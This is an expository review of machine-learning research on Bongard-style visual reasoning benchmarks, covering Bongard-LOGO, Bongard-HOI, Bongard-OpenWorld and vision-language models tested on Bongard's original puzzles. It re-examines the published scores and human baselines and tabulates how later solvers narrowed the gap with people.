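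Nie and colleagues describe the twelve people as evenly divided between experts and amateurs, but the average scores fit seven experts and five amateurs much better. The experts' published scores of 92.1%, 99.3% and 90.7% match 129, 139 and 127 correct answers out of 140, the total if seven people answer 20 questions each. Six people would give 120 answers, and no whole number out of 120 produces any of these scores. The amateurs' scores of 88.0%, 90.0% and 71.0% likewise fit 100 answers from five people. If the split was seven and five, the twelve people together averaged 90.4% on free-form shapes, 95.4% on basic shapes and 82.5% on abstract ones.

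There were only five amateurs, and their scores on abstract shapes had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 83%. The best networks' scores on the two abstract test sets, 63.9% and 65.4%, are within that range. On free-form shapes, the same calculation gives 79% to 97%, which is clearly above the best network's 66.3%. The results therefore show that careful people did much better than the networks on all three types of problem, but not that careless people did better on the abstract ones.

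The experts beat the amateurs by 4 points on free-form shapes, 9 on basic shapes and 20 on abstract shapes. The instructions may have helped most where the rules were least familiar, though effort could also explain the pattern, because the abstract problems took people longer. The 25 attributes include "self-transposed", meaning that the shape looks the same after half a turn, and "balanced two", meaning that its two parts have similar areas. Few people would think of either without a hint, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract problems are hard for anyone who doesn't clearly understand the attributes. The experts probably learned some of the attributes from the instructions, while the networks had to learn all of them from the training problems.

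### Three properties of human perception

Nie and colleagues suggest that the networks did badly mainly because they lack three properties of human perception.

Nie and colleagues call one of these context-dependent perception, meaning that the right description of a picture depends on the other pictures. Linhares made the same argument about Bongard's own puzzles, with the same example of crossing lines, in which a shape has four straight lines in one problem and six in another. Nie and colleagues add that ordinary image classifiers describe each picture without considering the others.

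"Bongard-LOGO" uses the term "analogy-making perception" for the ability to treat one thing as another. In a basic-shape problem, a row of small circles can stand in for the straight side of a trapezoid, but in a free-form problem the circles are part of the rule. A solver has to know when the style of a stroke matters.

The last property is that people can learn from a few examples even when the vocabulary of shapes is infinite. Most free-form shapes have no name, so a learner can't match them to a stored list of categories. Two commands and five styles give ten kinds of stroke, so nine strokes can combine in a billion ways, before counting differences in length and angle.

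Nie and colleagues made a second set of 12,000 problems, all free-form, to separate these explanations. The style of a stroke always matters in this set, and the solver rarely needs context to interpret a shape, so the first two properties should make little difference. The best test score rose from 66.3% to 74.5%, and the best training score from 81.2% to 96.4%. Experts scored 92.1%, and Nie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the infinite vocabulary.

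However, the experiment changed two things at once. The original collection had only 3,600 free-form problems, 600 of them in the test set, so the networks now had more than three times as much training on free-form shapes. That alone could explain part of the improvement. The gains also varied between networks. Prototypical networks rose only from 64.6% to 68.5%, while WReN-Bongard rose from chance to 74.5%, the best score of all.

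The results for the other methods don't fit the explanation from context very well either. SNAIL, WReN-Bongard and CNN-Baseline all combine information from several pictures inside the network. They scored lower on every test set than prototypical networks and both versions of Meta-Baseline, which encode each picture separately and compare only the finished vectors. Access to context was therefore not enough, though context may still matter, because a network can have access to the other pictures and fail to learn how to use them.

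The reviewers of Nie and colleagues' paper liked the test more than these claims, which some found "unnecessarily strong", according to the summary of the reviews. One reviewer also objected that people learn such concepts from much richer visual experience than simple line drawings. The same reviewer advised treating the networks' scores with caution, because researchers who introduce a new test have little reason to look for the strongest possible network.

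### What a better-trained network could do

Later results support that last warning. In *Triple-CFN*, Song and Yuan (2024) trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with a contrastive loss, which pushes the vectors of positive examples towards each other and away from those of the negative examples in the same problem. The network still encodes each picture separately. They trained it once on all the problems together, then separately on each type.

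| Solver | Free-form | Basic shapes | New combinations | New attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the 2020 comparison | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| ResNet-18, all types together | 88.1 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, each type separately | 97.9 | 99.0 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| "Amateur" people | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 (pooled) | 71.0 (pooled) |
| "Expert" people | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 (pooled) | 90.7 (pooled) |

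With separate training, the network did better than the experts on free-form shapes and about as well on basic ones. The free-form test shapes were one stroke longer than any it had trained on, while the basic-shape problems combined familiar shapes in new pairs. An infinite vocabulary is therefore not a barrier to convolutional networks in general, and most of the gap Nie and colleagues found on these two problem types came from their particular networks and training methods.

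The reason for Song and Yuan's higher accuracy is less clear. Network size may have helped, since ResNet-18 is larger than ResNet-15 and Nie and colleagues had found that accuracy generally fell when they made their network smaller. The contrastive loss can't be the whole explanation, because Raghuraman and colleagues trained ResNet-15 with a similar loss and averaged only 67.1% across the four test sets when they labelled each query by the nearer prototype. Song and Yuan's network averaged about 84% when it trained on all the problems together.

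The scores from separate training are also better evidence that the different types of problem interfere with each other. On free-form shapes, the network's score rose from 88.1% to 97.9% without any extra free-form training problems. Song and Yuan conclude that the same arrangement of pixels needs a different encoding for different kinds of rule, and that a single picture isn't enough to determine which encoding to use. This is close to Nie and colleagues' point about context, and it matches the example with the zigzag sides. But this interference accounts for only about ten points on free-form shapes and one on basic shapes.

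The abstract problems remained difficult for ResNet-18, which scored about 76% on both abstract test sets, above the amateurs' average but well below the experts' 90.7%. Training it separately on the abstract problems lowered its scores slightly, so interference from the other types of problem can't explain the gap with the experts. The abstract rules could still interfere with one another, since a shape that is convex but not symmetric is a positive example of one rule and a negative example of another.

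The negative examples may also be partly to blame. Song and Yuan's *D4C* (2024) argues that a network trained to separate two sets of pictures will learn whatever difference separates them, which may not be the intended rule if the negative examples are poorly chosen. For free-form shapes, the generator follows Bongard's practice of using near-matching negative examples. In the abstract problems, two attributes such as "four straight lines" and "contains a quadrangle" will often occur together, and only a well-chosen negative example can show which is the rule. Song and Yuan added pictures from other problems as extra negative examples and report that this improved accuracy, though the extra pictures also gave the network more to learn from.

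## 2022 to 2024: photographs, and networks that compare the examples with one another

Bongard-LOGO's images are clean black lines on white, so a network that does well on them might still fail to find a rule in ordinary photographs, where objects vary in appearance and backgrounds are cluttered. But a network can train on millions of other photographs beforehand. Two tests published in 2022 and 2023 kept Bongard's format of six positive and six negative examples but replaced the drawings with photographs.

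### Rules about what people do with objects

In *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), each rule combines an action with an object, such as riding a bicycle or peeling an orange. "HOI" stands for human-object interaction. The negative examples show the same kind of object with a different action. For instance, if the positive examples show people washing dogs, the negative ones might show people walking or feeding them, so recognizing the dog doesn't help to sort a query image.

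The photographs came from an existing collection with labels for 80 kinds of object and 117 actions. Some of these actions overlap. A person eating a carrot is usually also holding it, so a photograph of this can't be a negative example for "hold carrot". Jiang and colleagues merged overlapping labels, as well as labels for actions that look alike, such as scratching and petting a cat. They also cropped each photograph to one person and one object.

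The networks trained on about 23,000 problems. The 13,941 test problems form four sets, depending on whether the action and the object had appeared in the training rules. For example, a network trained on the rule "sitting on a bed" might have to learn "sitting on a bench". In the set where both are new, it might have to learn "shearing sheep". The table shows the percentage of query images sorted correctly.

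| Solver | Both familiar | New object | New action | Both new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Baseline, the best few-shot learner | 56.5 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Interaction detector trained on every action and object | 59.5 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| People | 87.2 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 91.4 |

Meta-Baseline scored only about one point lower when both the action and the object were new. It could hardly solve problems with familiar rules either, so unfamiliar rules were not its main difficulty.

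Unlike the other networks, the detector in the second row had been trained on all the actions and objects in the test. It listed the interactions it detected in each picture and discarded any that appeared in a negative example. It then chose as its rule the most common interaction left among the positive examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude from its low score that the test requires reasoning as well as recognizing actions. But this procedure would nearly always find the rule if the detections were right. In the failure they illustrate, the detector mistook eating a cake for holding one. The procedure also discards the correct rule if the detector wrongly reports that interaction in even one negative example. If that happened in 10% of negative pictures, the detector would lose the rule in 47% of problems. The low score is therefore better evidence of unreliable perception than of poor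 reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues selected 35 reliable workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a short tutorial with example relationships. Three workers tried each test problem, so if the 35 shared the work equally, each sorted about 1,200 pictures. Jiang and colleagues call them "amateurs", but they had far more practice than most people in such studies.

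The researchers also removed the 2.5% of problems that all three workers got wrong, and calculated the human score from the rest. Including those problems would lower the score by about two points. Removing them was reasonable, because most were probably mislabelled or ambiguous. If each worker independently got 10% of problems wrong, all three would be wrong on only one problem in a thousand.

A better encoder raised scores much more than any of the few-shot methods. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a prototypical network first trained on ImageNet scored 58.3%, even with the people and objects already marked for it. In *Bongard-OpenWorld*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave the same method an OpenCLIP encoder trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and it scored 71.3%. They point out that such an encoder has probably seen every action and object in the test, including those meant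 to be new. That weakens the test of generalization, though people also come to the test having seen common actions such as sitting on a bench.

### Rules from an open vocabulary

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that couldn't be solved so easily just by knowing many familiar concepts. Bongard-OpenWorld has 1,010 problems, each with its own rule. Most of the rules, such as "animals are running", came from captions of pictures on the web. For about a quarter of the rules, people supplied a concept that requires some general knowledge, such as high-calorie food, animals of the cat family or a building in the US capital.

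ChatGPT expanded each rule into ten descriptions of positive pictures, adding irrelevant details as distractors. For the negative pictures, it wrote ten descriptions that matched only part of the rule. Annotators then searched the web for photographs that fitted the descriptions. The negative examples for "person riding bicycle" include people pushing or carrying a bicycle, and those for "rusty bolts" include rusty nails and rusty wires.

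The researchers used 610 problems for training, 200 for choosing settings and 200 for testing, with two query images per problem. They tried four approaches: few-shot learners, language models that worked from written captions, models that took the pictures directly, and a program that applied logical operations to concepts extracted from captions.

| Solver | Query images sorted correctly |
|---|---|
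| SNAIL, starting from random weights | 49.8% |
| SNAIL, encoder trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 58.5% |
| SNAIL, OpenCLIP encoder | 61.3% |
| SNAIL, OpenCLIP encoder, also trained to write captions | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 with captions from another model | 63.8% |
| GPT-4V with the pictures | 54.0% |
| Logical operations on extracted concepts | 55.5% |
| People | 91.0% |

With 400 query images, a score near 64% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. SNAIL's lead over GPT-4 could therefore be due to chance, and the benefit of learning to write captions is uncertain. People's lead of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance.

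In one failure, the rule involved snow-covered tree branches, and the query image showed a bird on such a branch. The captioning model described the bird but not the snow, so GPT-4 put the query on the wrong side, even though it had found the right rule from the other captions. Wu and colleagues argue that a photograph contains too much detail to describe in full, so a captioning model needs information about what the other pictures show. Linhares had made much the same argument about Bongard's drawings. Letting the language model ask the captioning model follow-up questions helped in one example with GPT-4, but ChatGPT's overall score fell from 58.8% to 49.3%.

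The way Wu and colleagues chose the query images makes these scores harder to interpret. Annotators collected several candidates for each problem, and the researchers picked the positive candidate whose CLIP vector was furthest from the average vector of the positive examples. They chose the negative query in a similar way. As a result, a classifier that gave each query the label of the set of examples it resembled more was right only 10.5% of the time with OpenCLIP vectors, and about 15% of the time with vectors from two other encoders.

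A solver that always gave the opposite answer would therefore score between 85% and 90% without knowing any of the rules. The training problems were made in the same way, so the trained networks could have learned some of this trick, but their scores show that they didn't learn much of it. Wu and colleagues also chose pictures that misled a network, not pictures that misled people. This made the test harder for networks in particular and accounts for part of the 27-point gap.

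### Faulty labels in Bongard-OpenWorld

Some of the labels are also wrong. Wüst and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, document four faulty problems from the test set:

- For "wooden floor living room", the positive examples include a dining area and a staircase.
- For "tomato dishes", one of the negative examples is a tomato dish. A pizza is a positive example, but the negative query is a pizza with tomatoes.
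- For "gift box pink ribbon", the ribbons in both query images are white.
- For "statue buddha intricate carvings", the positive query shows Hindu deities.

They call such errors systematic and consider the scores on the affected problems close to meaningless. Four examples don't show how common the errors are, but the human score gives a rough limit. If people guessed on every faulty query and were right about all the others, their score of 91% would mean that 18% of the queries were faulty. If they made any other mistakes, the share would be lower. Even a perfect solver would then score about 91%, so faulty queries can't explain why networks scored 64%. A wrong label among the examples could still mislead a network more than it misleads a person, who may disregard it.

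Raghuraman and colleagues found many wrong labels in Bongard-HOI as well. They checked the training problems by hand and kept 2,196 of the 23,041, partly to remove errors and to balance the rules. Their best network scored 72.5% after training on these problems and 72.1% after training on all of them, so errors in the training labels did little harm.

### Were the networks underestimated?

Nie and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and others took the low scores on Bongard tests as a sign that neural networks in general lack something. Raghuraman and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Most of the methods encoded each picture separately, without adjusting for the rest of the problem, which was also the handicap in the earlier example with the zigzag sides. For example, in one Bongard-HOI problem, all twelve examples include a laptop and the rule is that someone is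 reading it, so a solver should ignore the laptops themselves.

Their remedy is to standardize the features within each problem. For every feature, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the twelve examples. Each value f then becomes

(f − μ) / σ.

The query goes through the same conversion but doesn't contribute to μ or σ. The step has no weights to train and doesn't use the labels.

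For example, suppose the encoder gives each picture two numbers, one for how large the laptop appears and one for how directly the person is looking at the screen. The laptop's size has nothing to do with the rule, but laptops happen to appear larger on average in the negative examples.

| Pictures | Size of laptop | Gaze at screen |
|---|---|---|
| Three positive examples | 3 | 3 |
| Three positive examples | 11 | 3 |
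| Three negative examples | 9 | 1 |
| Three negative examples | 17 | 1 |
| Query, which should be positive | 13 | 3 |

The positive prototype is (7, 3) and the negative one is (13, 1). The query's squared distance is 6² + 0² = 36 from the positive prototype and 0² + 2² = 4 from the negative one. The classifier therefore wrongly labels the query negative, because the laptop's size varies much more than the gaze.

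Across the twelve examples, size has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, while gaze has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. After standardization, the prototypes are (−0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1), and the query is (0.6, 1). The query's squared distance is now 1.2² = 1.44 from the positive prototype and 2² = 4 from the negative one, so the classifier labels the query correctly. This improvement comes from dividing by the standard deviations. Subtracting the mean from every vector leaves the distances unchanged, though it does affect classifiers that compare the angles between vectors.

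Standardization rescales features whether or not they are relevant, so it also magnifies irrelevant ones that vary little. A feature that has one value in all the positive examples and another in all the negative ones adds 4 to the squared distance between the standardized prototypes. An irrelevant feature adds 4/11 on average, if every way of dividing its twelve values between the positive and negative examples is equally likely. Eleven irrelevant features therefore add as much, on average, as one feature that fully separates the examples. The CLIP vectors in this study had 1,024 features.

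### What standardization achieved

Raghuraman and colleagues tried three simple classifiers. The first chose the nearer prototype, the second used the labels of the most similar examples (the nearest neighbours), and the third was a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sides. They trained their own encoder for Bongard-LOGO and used CLIP without further training for Bongard-HOI. The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets of each collection.

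| Classifier | Drawings, unadjusted | Drawings, standardized | Photographs, unadjusted | Photographs, standardized over the whole training set | Photographs, standardized within each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 67.1 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| Support vector machine | 69.2 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 74.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 69.4 |

Standardizing within each problem improved all three classifiers, by 5 to 10 points on drawings and 1 to 6 on photographs. But some of the benefit came from putting the features on a sensible scale rather than from comparing the examples. The second-to-last column shows the results when the researchers calculated μ and σ once from all the training pictures and used the same values in every problem. This adds no information about the problem at hand, yet it gave the support vector machine all of its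 improvement on photographs and the prototypes about half of theirs.

The researchers also credit much of their success on drawings to training the encoder with a contrastive loss. Without standardization, however, their nearest-prototype classifier only matched the best network of 2020.

### A transformer over all the examples

Raghuraman and colleagues' other remedy was to train a network to compare the examples. They gave a transformer the twelve standardized vectors, each marked as positive or negative. Its attention steps can adjust each vector based on the other eleven. The transformer then produces a flat boundary for classifying the query.

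A support vector machine served as its teacher. For each training problem, the support vector machine found a boundary using all the pictures, including the queries. The transformer had to produce the same boundary from a random selection of the examples. On photographs, the researchers also sometimes switched the labels of two examples. Writing h for the teacher's boundary and ĥ for the transformer's, both as lists of numbers, the error to be reduced was

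1 − (ĥ · h) / (|ĥ| |h|),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. With some of the evidence missing, the transformer could succeed only by learning from many problems what kind of boundary was likely. This gave it a form of prior knowledge, which a support vector machine that starts afresh on each problem lacks.

The trained transformer averaged 75.3% on drawings and 72.5% on photographs, each between one and two points better than the standardized support vector machine. Adapting CLIP's weights to Bongard-HOI raised the score on photographs to 76.4%. GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, scored 65.0% on the drawings.

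Raghuraman and colleagues report that their network scored about 8 points below the "amateurs" on Bongard-LOGO, but this comparison counts the human score on abstract shapes once and the network's two scores separately. If the human score is counted for both abstract test sets, the amateurs average 80.0% and the experts 93.2%, which puts the network about 5 points behind the amateurs and 18 behind the experts.

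The method helped much less on Bongard's own kind of puzzle. The researchers applied the networks they had trained on Bongard-LOGO to roughly 200 puzzles, including the original hundred. They held back one picture from each side as queries and repeated this for every pair. The transformer scored 60.8%, and standardization improved the simple classifiers by at most 1.3 points. This is to be expected because the rules in Bongard-LOGO never depend on size or position, so the encoder had learned to ignore properties that many of Bongard's puzzles depend on.

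### Higher scores on Bongard-LOGO

Song and Yuan published two other approaches in the same year as their contrastive training of ResNet-18, which had already beaten the 2020 networks. *Solving the Clustering Reasoning Problems by Modeling a Deep-Learning-Based Probabilistic Model* (Song and Yuan, 2024) treats the pictures on each side of a problem as a sample from a larger cloud of possible pictures. During training, the method randomly splits a problem's positive examples into two groups and adjusts the encoder so that these groups form similar clouds and the negative examples form a different one. It compares clouds using the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the work needed to move the points of one cloud onto the other. This version averaged 78% on the four test sets, and a fuller probabilistic model called PMoC averaged 85%.

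Their *D4C* adds a second network that generates difficult negative examples as feature vectors instead of pictures. This network trains to produce examples that the solver rates as close to the positive ones. The solver then trains to reject them, and the two networks take turns. The generated examples are meant to make the solver learn a tighter version of the rule than it would from the original negative examples.

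The generated examples contributed only a small part of the accuracy. Song and Yuan's new solver, which combines ResNet-18 with a transformer, averaged 85.8% accuracy by itself and 86.8% with D4C. Adding rotated and flipped copies of the training problems raised these averages to 88.4% and 90.7%, respectively.

Song and Yuan didn't test these solvers on photographs or on Bongard's originals, so there is no direct evidence that what they learned applies beyond Bongard-LOGO. Results on another puzzle suggest that it might not. Song and Yuan trained a related network on PGM, a large collection of puzzles where the solver completes a grid of figures by choosing among eight options. The network scored 99.0% on test puzzles of the same kind as the training puzzles. When the test puzzles had rules about the colour of shapes and none of the training puzzles did, it scored 13.6%, against 12.5% for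 guessing. It had scored 12.8% without the generated examples, so D4C hardly helped on this test.

In a related experiment, the researchers compared how the sister network represented 20 grid puzzles that all followed the same rules. Its representations of the rules were consistent within each puzzle but differed between puzzles. The network could evidently judge whether the pictures in a grid belonged together without representing their shared rule the same way in every puzzle.

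### What was left of the 2020 gap

For each test, the table compares the best networks at the time of the test's release with the best of the trained solvers described here. The 2020 figures for Bongard-LOGO are for networks trained only on the pictures.

| Test set | Best network at first | Later solver | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-LOGO, free-form shapes | 66.3 | 95.0 | 92.1 (experts), 88.0 (amateurs) |
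| Bongard-LOGO, basic shapes | 73.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 (experts), 90.0 (amateurs) |
| Bongard-LOGO, new combinations | 63.9 | 84.1 | 90.7 (experts), 71.0 (amateurs) |
| Bongard-LOGO, new attribute | 65.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 (experts), 71.0 (amateurs) |
| Bongard-HOI | 55.8 | 76.4 | 91.4 |

On Bongard-LOGO, better training, larger networks and more varied practice closed about nine-tenths of the average gap with the experts, without turning the drawings into symbols or searching through explicit rules. The low scores of 2020 were therefore mostly due to the particular networks tested. If the twelve people in Nie and colleagues' study were seven experts and five amateurs, as their scores suggest, the 2024 solver did slightly better than the average of all twelve on every type of problem.

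The experts still led by about seven points on abstract shapes. The seven experts' scores varied enough that the average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, so the lead is probably real but could be small. The solver also needed thousands of practice problems with almost the same attributes, while the experts had the instructions and a lifetime of looking at shapes.

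Comparing the examples played a smaller part in this progress than Raghuraman and colleagues' argument suggests. Song and Yuan's ResNet-18 encoded each picture separately and still averaged about 84%, well above the transformer that compared them. This shows that a good enough encoder can do well without much comparison. Comparison may still be useful, since the two teams' networks also differed in size and training.

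Later methods closed a little over half of the original gap between networks and people on Bongard-HOI, but people still led by 15 points. Most of the improvement came from CLIP's earlier training on captioned pictures. With CLIP features, even the nearest-prototype classifier, which had no training on Bongard problems, scored 68.9%. This supports the view that much of people's advantage comes from prior knowledge. But nobody had shown that a solver trained on one of these tests could handle another. Accuracy fell from 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO to 60.8% on Bongard's own style of puzzle, which suggests that practice on one family of rules transfers poorly to another.

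## 2024 to 2026: vision-language models take Bongard's original test

Networks trained on Bongard-LOGO could sort new images but not state a rule. Vision-language models can take the test as Bongard designed it, without any practice problems. In the winter of 2024–25, Wüst and colleagues gave eight of these models Bongard's hundred puzzles.

Each model received a puzzle's twelve drawings in a single image. The researchers asked it to describe the drawings, work out a rule for each side and write both rules. It had three attempts at each puzzle. The researchers then set the same puzzles in four easier forms. In two, the model chose the rule from a list. In the third, it was given the rule and had to sort the twelve drawings one at a time. In the fourth, it wrote twenty candidate rules, and the puzzle counted as solved if one of them was right. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out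 of 100.

| Model | Stated the rule | Chose it from 100 | Chose it from 10 | Sorted all twelve drawings | Listed it among 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 24 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 | 30 | 46 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 | 20 | 41 |
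| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 | 22 | 42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 32 |

The best model, o1, reasons at length before it answers. The list of a hundred rules raised o1's score but not GPT-4o's. Putting a rule into words was therefore probably not GPT-4o's main difficulty, since the list already contained the correct rule.

### Average people and the best people

For their human baseline, Wüst and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific whose first language was English. Participants worked through puzzles 2 to 100 in three sessions, and only those who attempted more than half of the puzzles in a session could return for the next. Twenty-three people finished. The researchers excluded two who had attempted too few puzzles and one who had typed nonsense, leaving twenty.

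The twenty people solved an average of about 47 of the 99 puzzles. The top five averaged about 63, and the best person solved 68. The same AI judge graded both people and models.

Wüst and colleagues conclude that a significant gap remains between people and machines. This is true of seven of the eight models, but for o1 it depends on which people the model is compared with. It scored four or five puzzles below the average participant, a small difference given that the judge disagreed with human experts on 9% of answers, but 25 puzzles below the best participant. Choosing the top five participants by score favours people who were lucky as well as able, though luck adds only a few points over 99 puzzles.

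o1 compares even less well with the university students Depeweg and colleagues had tested, who solved almost as many puzzles in 2 to 50 alone as o1 did in the whole collection. The online participants' published average on those 49 puzzles is 20, but Wüst and colleagues' puzzle-by-puzzle results add up to an average of 25.5, or 52%. If the second figure is right, the students were still far ahead of the online participants, but by somewhat less than the published comparison suggests.

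### People and models solved different puzzles

The researchers sorted the puzzles into five categories by their rules. "Concept" covers rules about a property that usually has a name, such as convex or triangular. "Spatial" covers rules about where things are or which way they turn. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, excluding puzzle 1, which served as an example for the human participants.

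| Kind of rule | Puzzles | All twenty people | Top five people | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 30 | 54 | 69 | 77 | 51 | 50 |
| Size | 6 | 53 | 57 | 67 | 39 | 28 |
| Number | 15 | 36 | 57 | 42 | 24 | 11 |
| Same or different | 7 | 47 | 74 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| Spatial | 41 | 46 | 60 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| All | 99 | 47 | 63 | 43 | 30 | 24 |

o1 did worse than the average person overall only because of the puzzles with spatial rules. It solved 17% of the 41 spatial puzzles, and no other model did better. It solved 61% of the other 58, compared with 48% for the average person and 65% for the top five.

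Part of o1's lead on named concepts may come from its vocabulary. It stated the rule for puzzle 4, convex versus concave, in two of three attempts, while none of the twenty people got credit for that puzzle.

Wüst and colleagues report 31 puzzles that most people solved and o1 failed, and 16 that o1 solved and most people failed. The first number is hard to reconcile with their other results. If a puzzle counts as solved when o1 got at least two of three attempts right, o1 solved 44. People didn't attempt one of these, puzzle 1, and most people failed 16, so most people must have solved the other 27. But in the puzzle-by-puzzle results, only 42 puzzles were solved by more than half of the participants. That leaves about 15 puzzles, not 31, that most people solved and o1 failed, which is roughly equal to the number that o1 solved and most people failed.

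The puzzles people solved still overlapped only modestly with those o1 solved. The two sets had about 27 puzzles in common, compared with about 18 expected by chance, so what is easy for a person is only a rough guide to what was easy for o1.

As a group, people also solved more of the puzzles. Of the 99 puzzles, 95 were solved by at least one person, whereas the eight models together solved 66 of the 100, even though each model had three attempts at every puzzle, for a total of 24 attempts per puzzle.

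### Sorting the drawings and listing candidate rules

A solver could fail a puzzle because it can't detect the relevant property or because it doesn't come up with the right rule. Sorting the drawings tests for the first problem, and listing candidate rules tests for the second.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at sorting, with all twelve labels right for 30 puzzles. The models differed much less on this test than on the original one. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 8 puzzles but correctly sorted the drawings of 22, about as many as o1. o1's large advantage in finding rules therefore didn't come from an ability to label single drawings.

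Some of the errors followed a simple pattern. Puzzle 16 contrasts clockwise and counterclockwise spirals, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL called all of them clockwise. In puzzle 55, a small circle sits beside a notch in a larger figure, and the question is whether the circle would be on the left or the right for someone looking out from inside the figure. Three models got the same six drawings right and the same six wrong. The answers tended to follow the circle's position in the frame, so these models seem to have answered a simpler question than the one they were given. Wüst and colleagues write that spirals may seem trivial to people, but only 5 of their 20 participants solved puzzle 16, and 9 solved puzzle 55.

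Puzzle 8, which contrasts figures on the right with figures on the left, shows the opposite problem, because the models could recognise the property but didn't identify it as the rule. Eighteen of the 20 people solved the puzzle. When asked about one drawing at a time, seven of the eight models labelled all twelve correctly, and the eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 94% of the time. No model stated the rule in any attempt or picked it from the list of a hundred. None had it among its twenty candidates either, although the instructions for that test gave "bottom half" against "upper half" as an example of a candidate.

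The layout may have made this puzzle harder, since "left" and "right" also name its two sides. Wüst and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using twelve separate images, and the totals hardly changed. The layout therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores in general, though it could still matter for this puzzle.

The candidate lists look much better than the stated rules. The right rule was among o1's candidates for 72 puzzles. LLaVA-OneVision solved 7 puzzles but listed the right rule for 32. This suggests that choosing among ideas was a large part of the difficulty, and Langenfeld and colleagues later built a solver that generates candidates and checks them. But lucky guesses and marking errors also favor the lists. Twenty guesses about size, number, symmetry and so on will sometimes include Bongard's rule whatever the drawings show. The judge's mistakes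 also add up across a list. If it marked each candidate separately and wrongly accepted 1% of the false ones, it would credit a model with the right rule in 18% of the puzzles where every candidate was wrong. A useful control would be to mark each list against the solution to a different puzzle.

### How can a model solve a puzzle whose drawings it can't sort?

Of the 44 puzzles that o1 solved in at least two attempts, it sorted all the drawings correctly for only 16. For the other 28, it put at least one drawing on the wrong side when told the rule, even though it had already stated that rule itself. This suggests to Wüst and colleagues that the models infer a likely rule from the drawings as a whole without applying it to each one.

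The scoring explains some of the mismatch. A model fails a puzzle if it mislabels even one of the twelve drawings, and o1 had one try at each drawing while the other models had three. o1 sorted 24 puzzles perfectly and made only one mistake on another 15. Overall, it labelled 77% of the drawings correctly. Nobody gave people this test, so we don't know how often a careful person would mislabel one drawing in a puzzle.

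Showing the drawings one at a time also removes the comparison that makes some rules clear. A medium-sized figure, for example, is "large" only next to smaller ones. In puzzle 2, which contrasts large figures with small ones, o1 stated the rule in all three attempts but labelled only 9 of the 12 drawings correctly.

In all three attempts, o1 chose the rule about clockwise and anticlockwise spirals from the list of a hundred, but it labelled only six of the twelve spirals correctly, the same as guessing. It probably found the rule by elimination. If every drawing on both sides contains a spiral, and only one rule on the list mentions spirals, a solver can pick that rule without seeing which way any of them turns. A model that has to state the rule itself can make a similar inference, because someone who divides twelve spirals into two groups is probably sorting them by direction. People may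 reason this way too. A correct rule is therefore weaker evidence of accurate perception than it seems.

The other possibility is that o1 remembered some of Bongard's published solutions. Memory can't fully explain its results, since the published solution to puzzle 8 is as easy to find as any other and no model produced it. Langenfeld and colleagues later checked for memorized answers and found little sign of them, although their check tested sorting rather than stating the rule.

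o1 did better on the puzzles whose drawings it sorted perfectly. It solved 16 of those 24 (67%), compared with 28 of the other 76 (37%). Better perception would probably have helped, but o1 evidently solved a surprising number of puzzles without it.

### The same rules in photographs

Vision-language models train mostly on photographs and other pictures from the web, so Bongard's drawings might simply be unlike most of their training data. Małkiński and colleagues tested this by expressing Bongard's own rules in photographs. Puzzle 36, for example, contrasts a triangle above a circle with a circle above a triangle, and in their version the shapes are parts of real objects.

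Their collection, Bongard-RWR, has 60 problems. GPT-4o described each of Bongard's rules as it might appear in real scenes, a program searched a photo library for matching pictures, and GPT-4o chose the suitable ones. This process produced only 12 of the problems without human help. The researchers replaced some of the pictures in 24 others and made the remaining 24 by hand, in some cases by building a scene and photographing it.

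They tested eight models from 2024 on these problems, on Bongard's originals, and on 100 problems each from Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, the two earlier collections of photographs. The models tried to state the rule under several setups. In one, they received the whole puzzle as a single image. In another, they described each picture separately and then worked from the descriptions. The table gives the best model's score for each combination. The last row comes from a further test in which the model chose among 16 rules.

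| Task | Bongard's drawings | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule from the whole puzzle | 17% | 35% | 40% | 8% |
| State the rule from its own descriptions | 21% | 45% | 57% | 22% |
| Put two new images on the right sides | 75% | 99% | 96% | 43% |
| Choose the rule from 16 | 70% | 99% | 100% | 38% |

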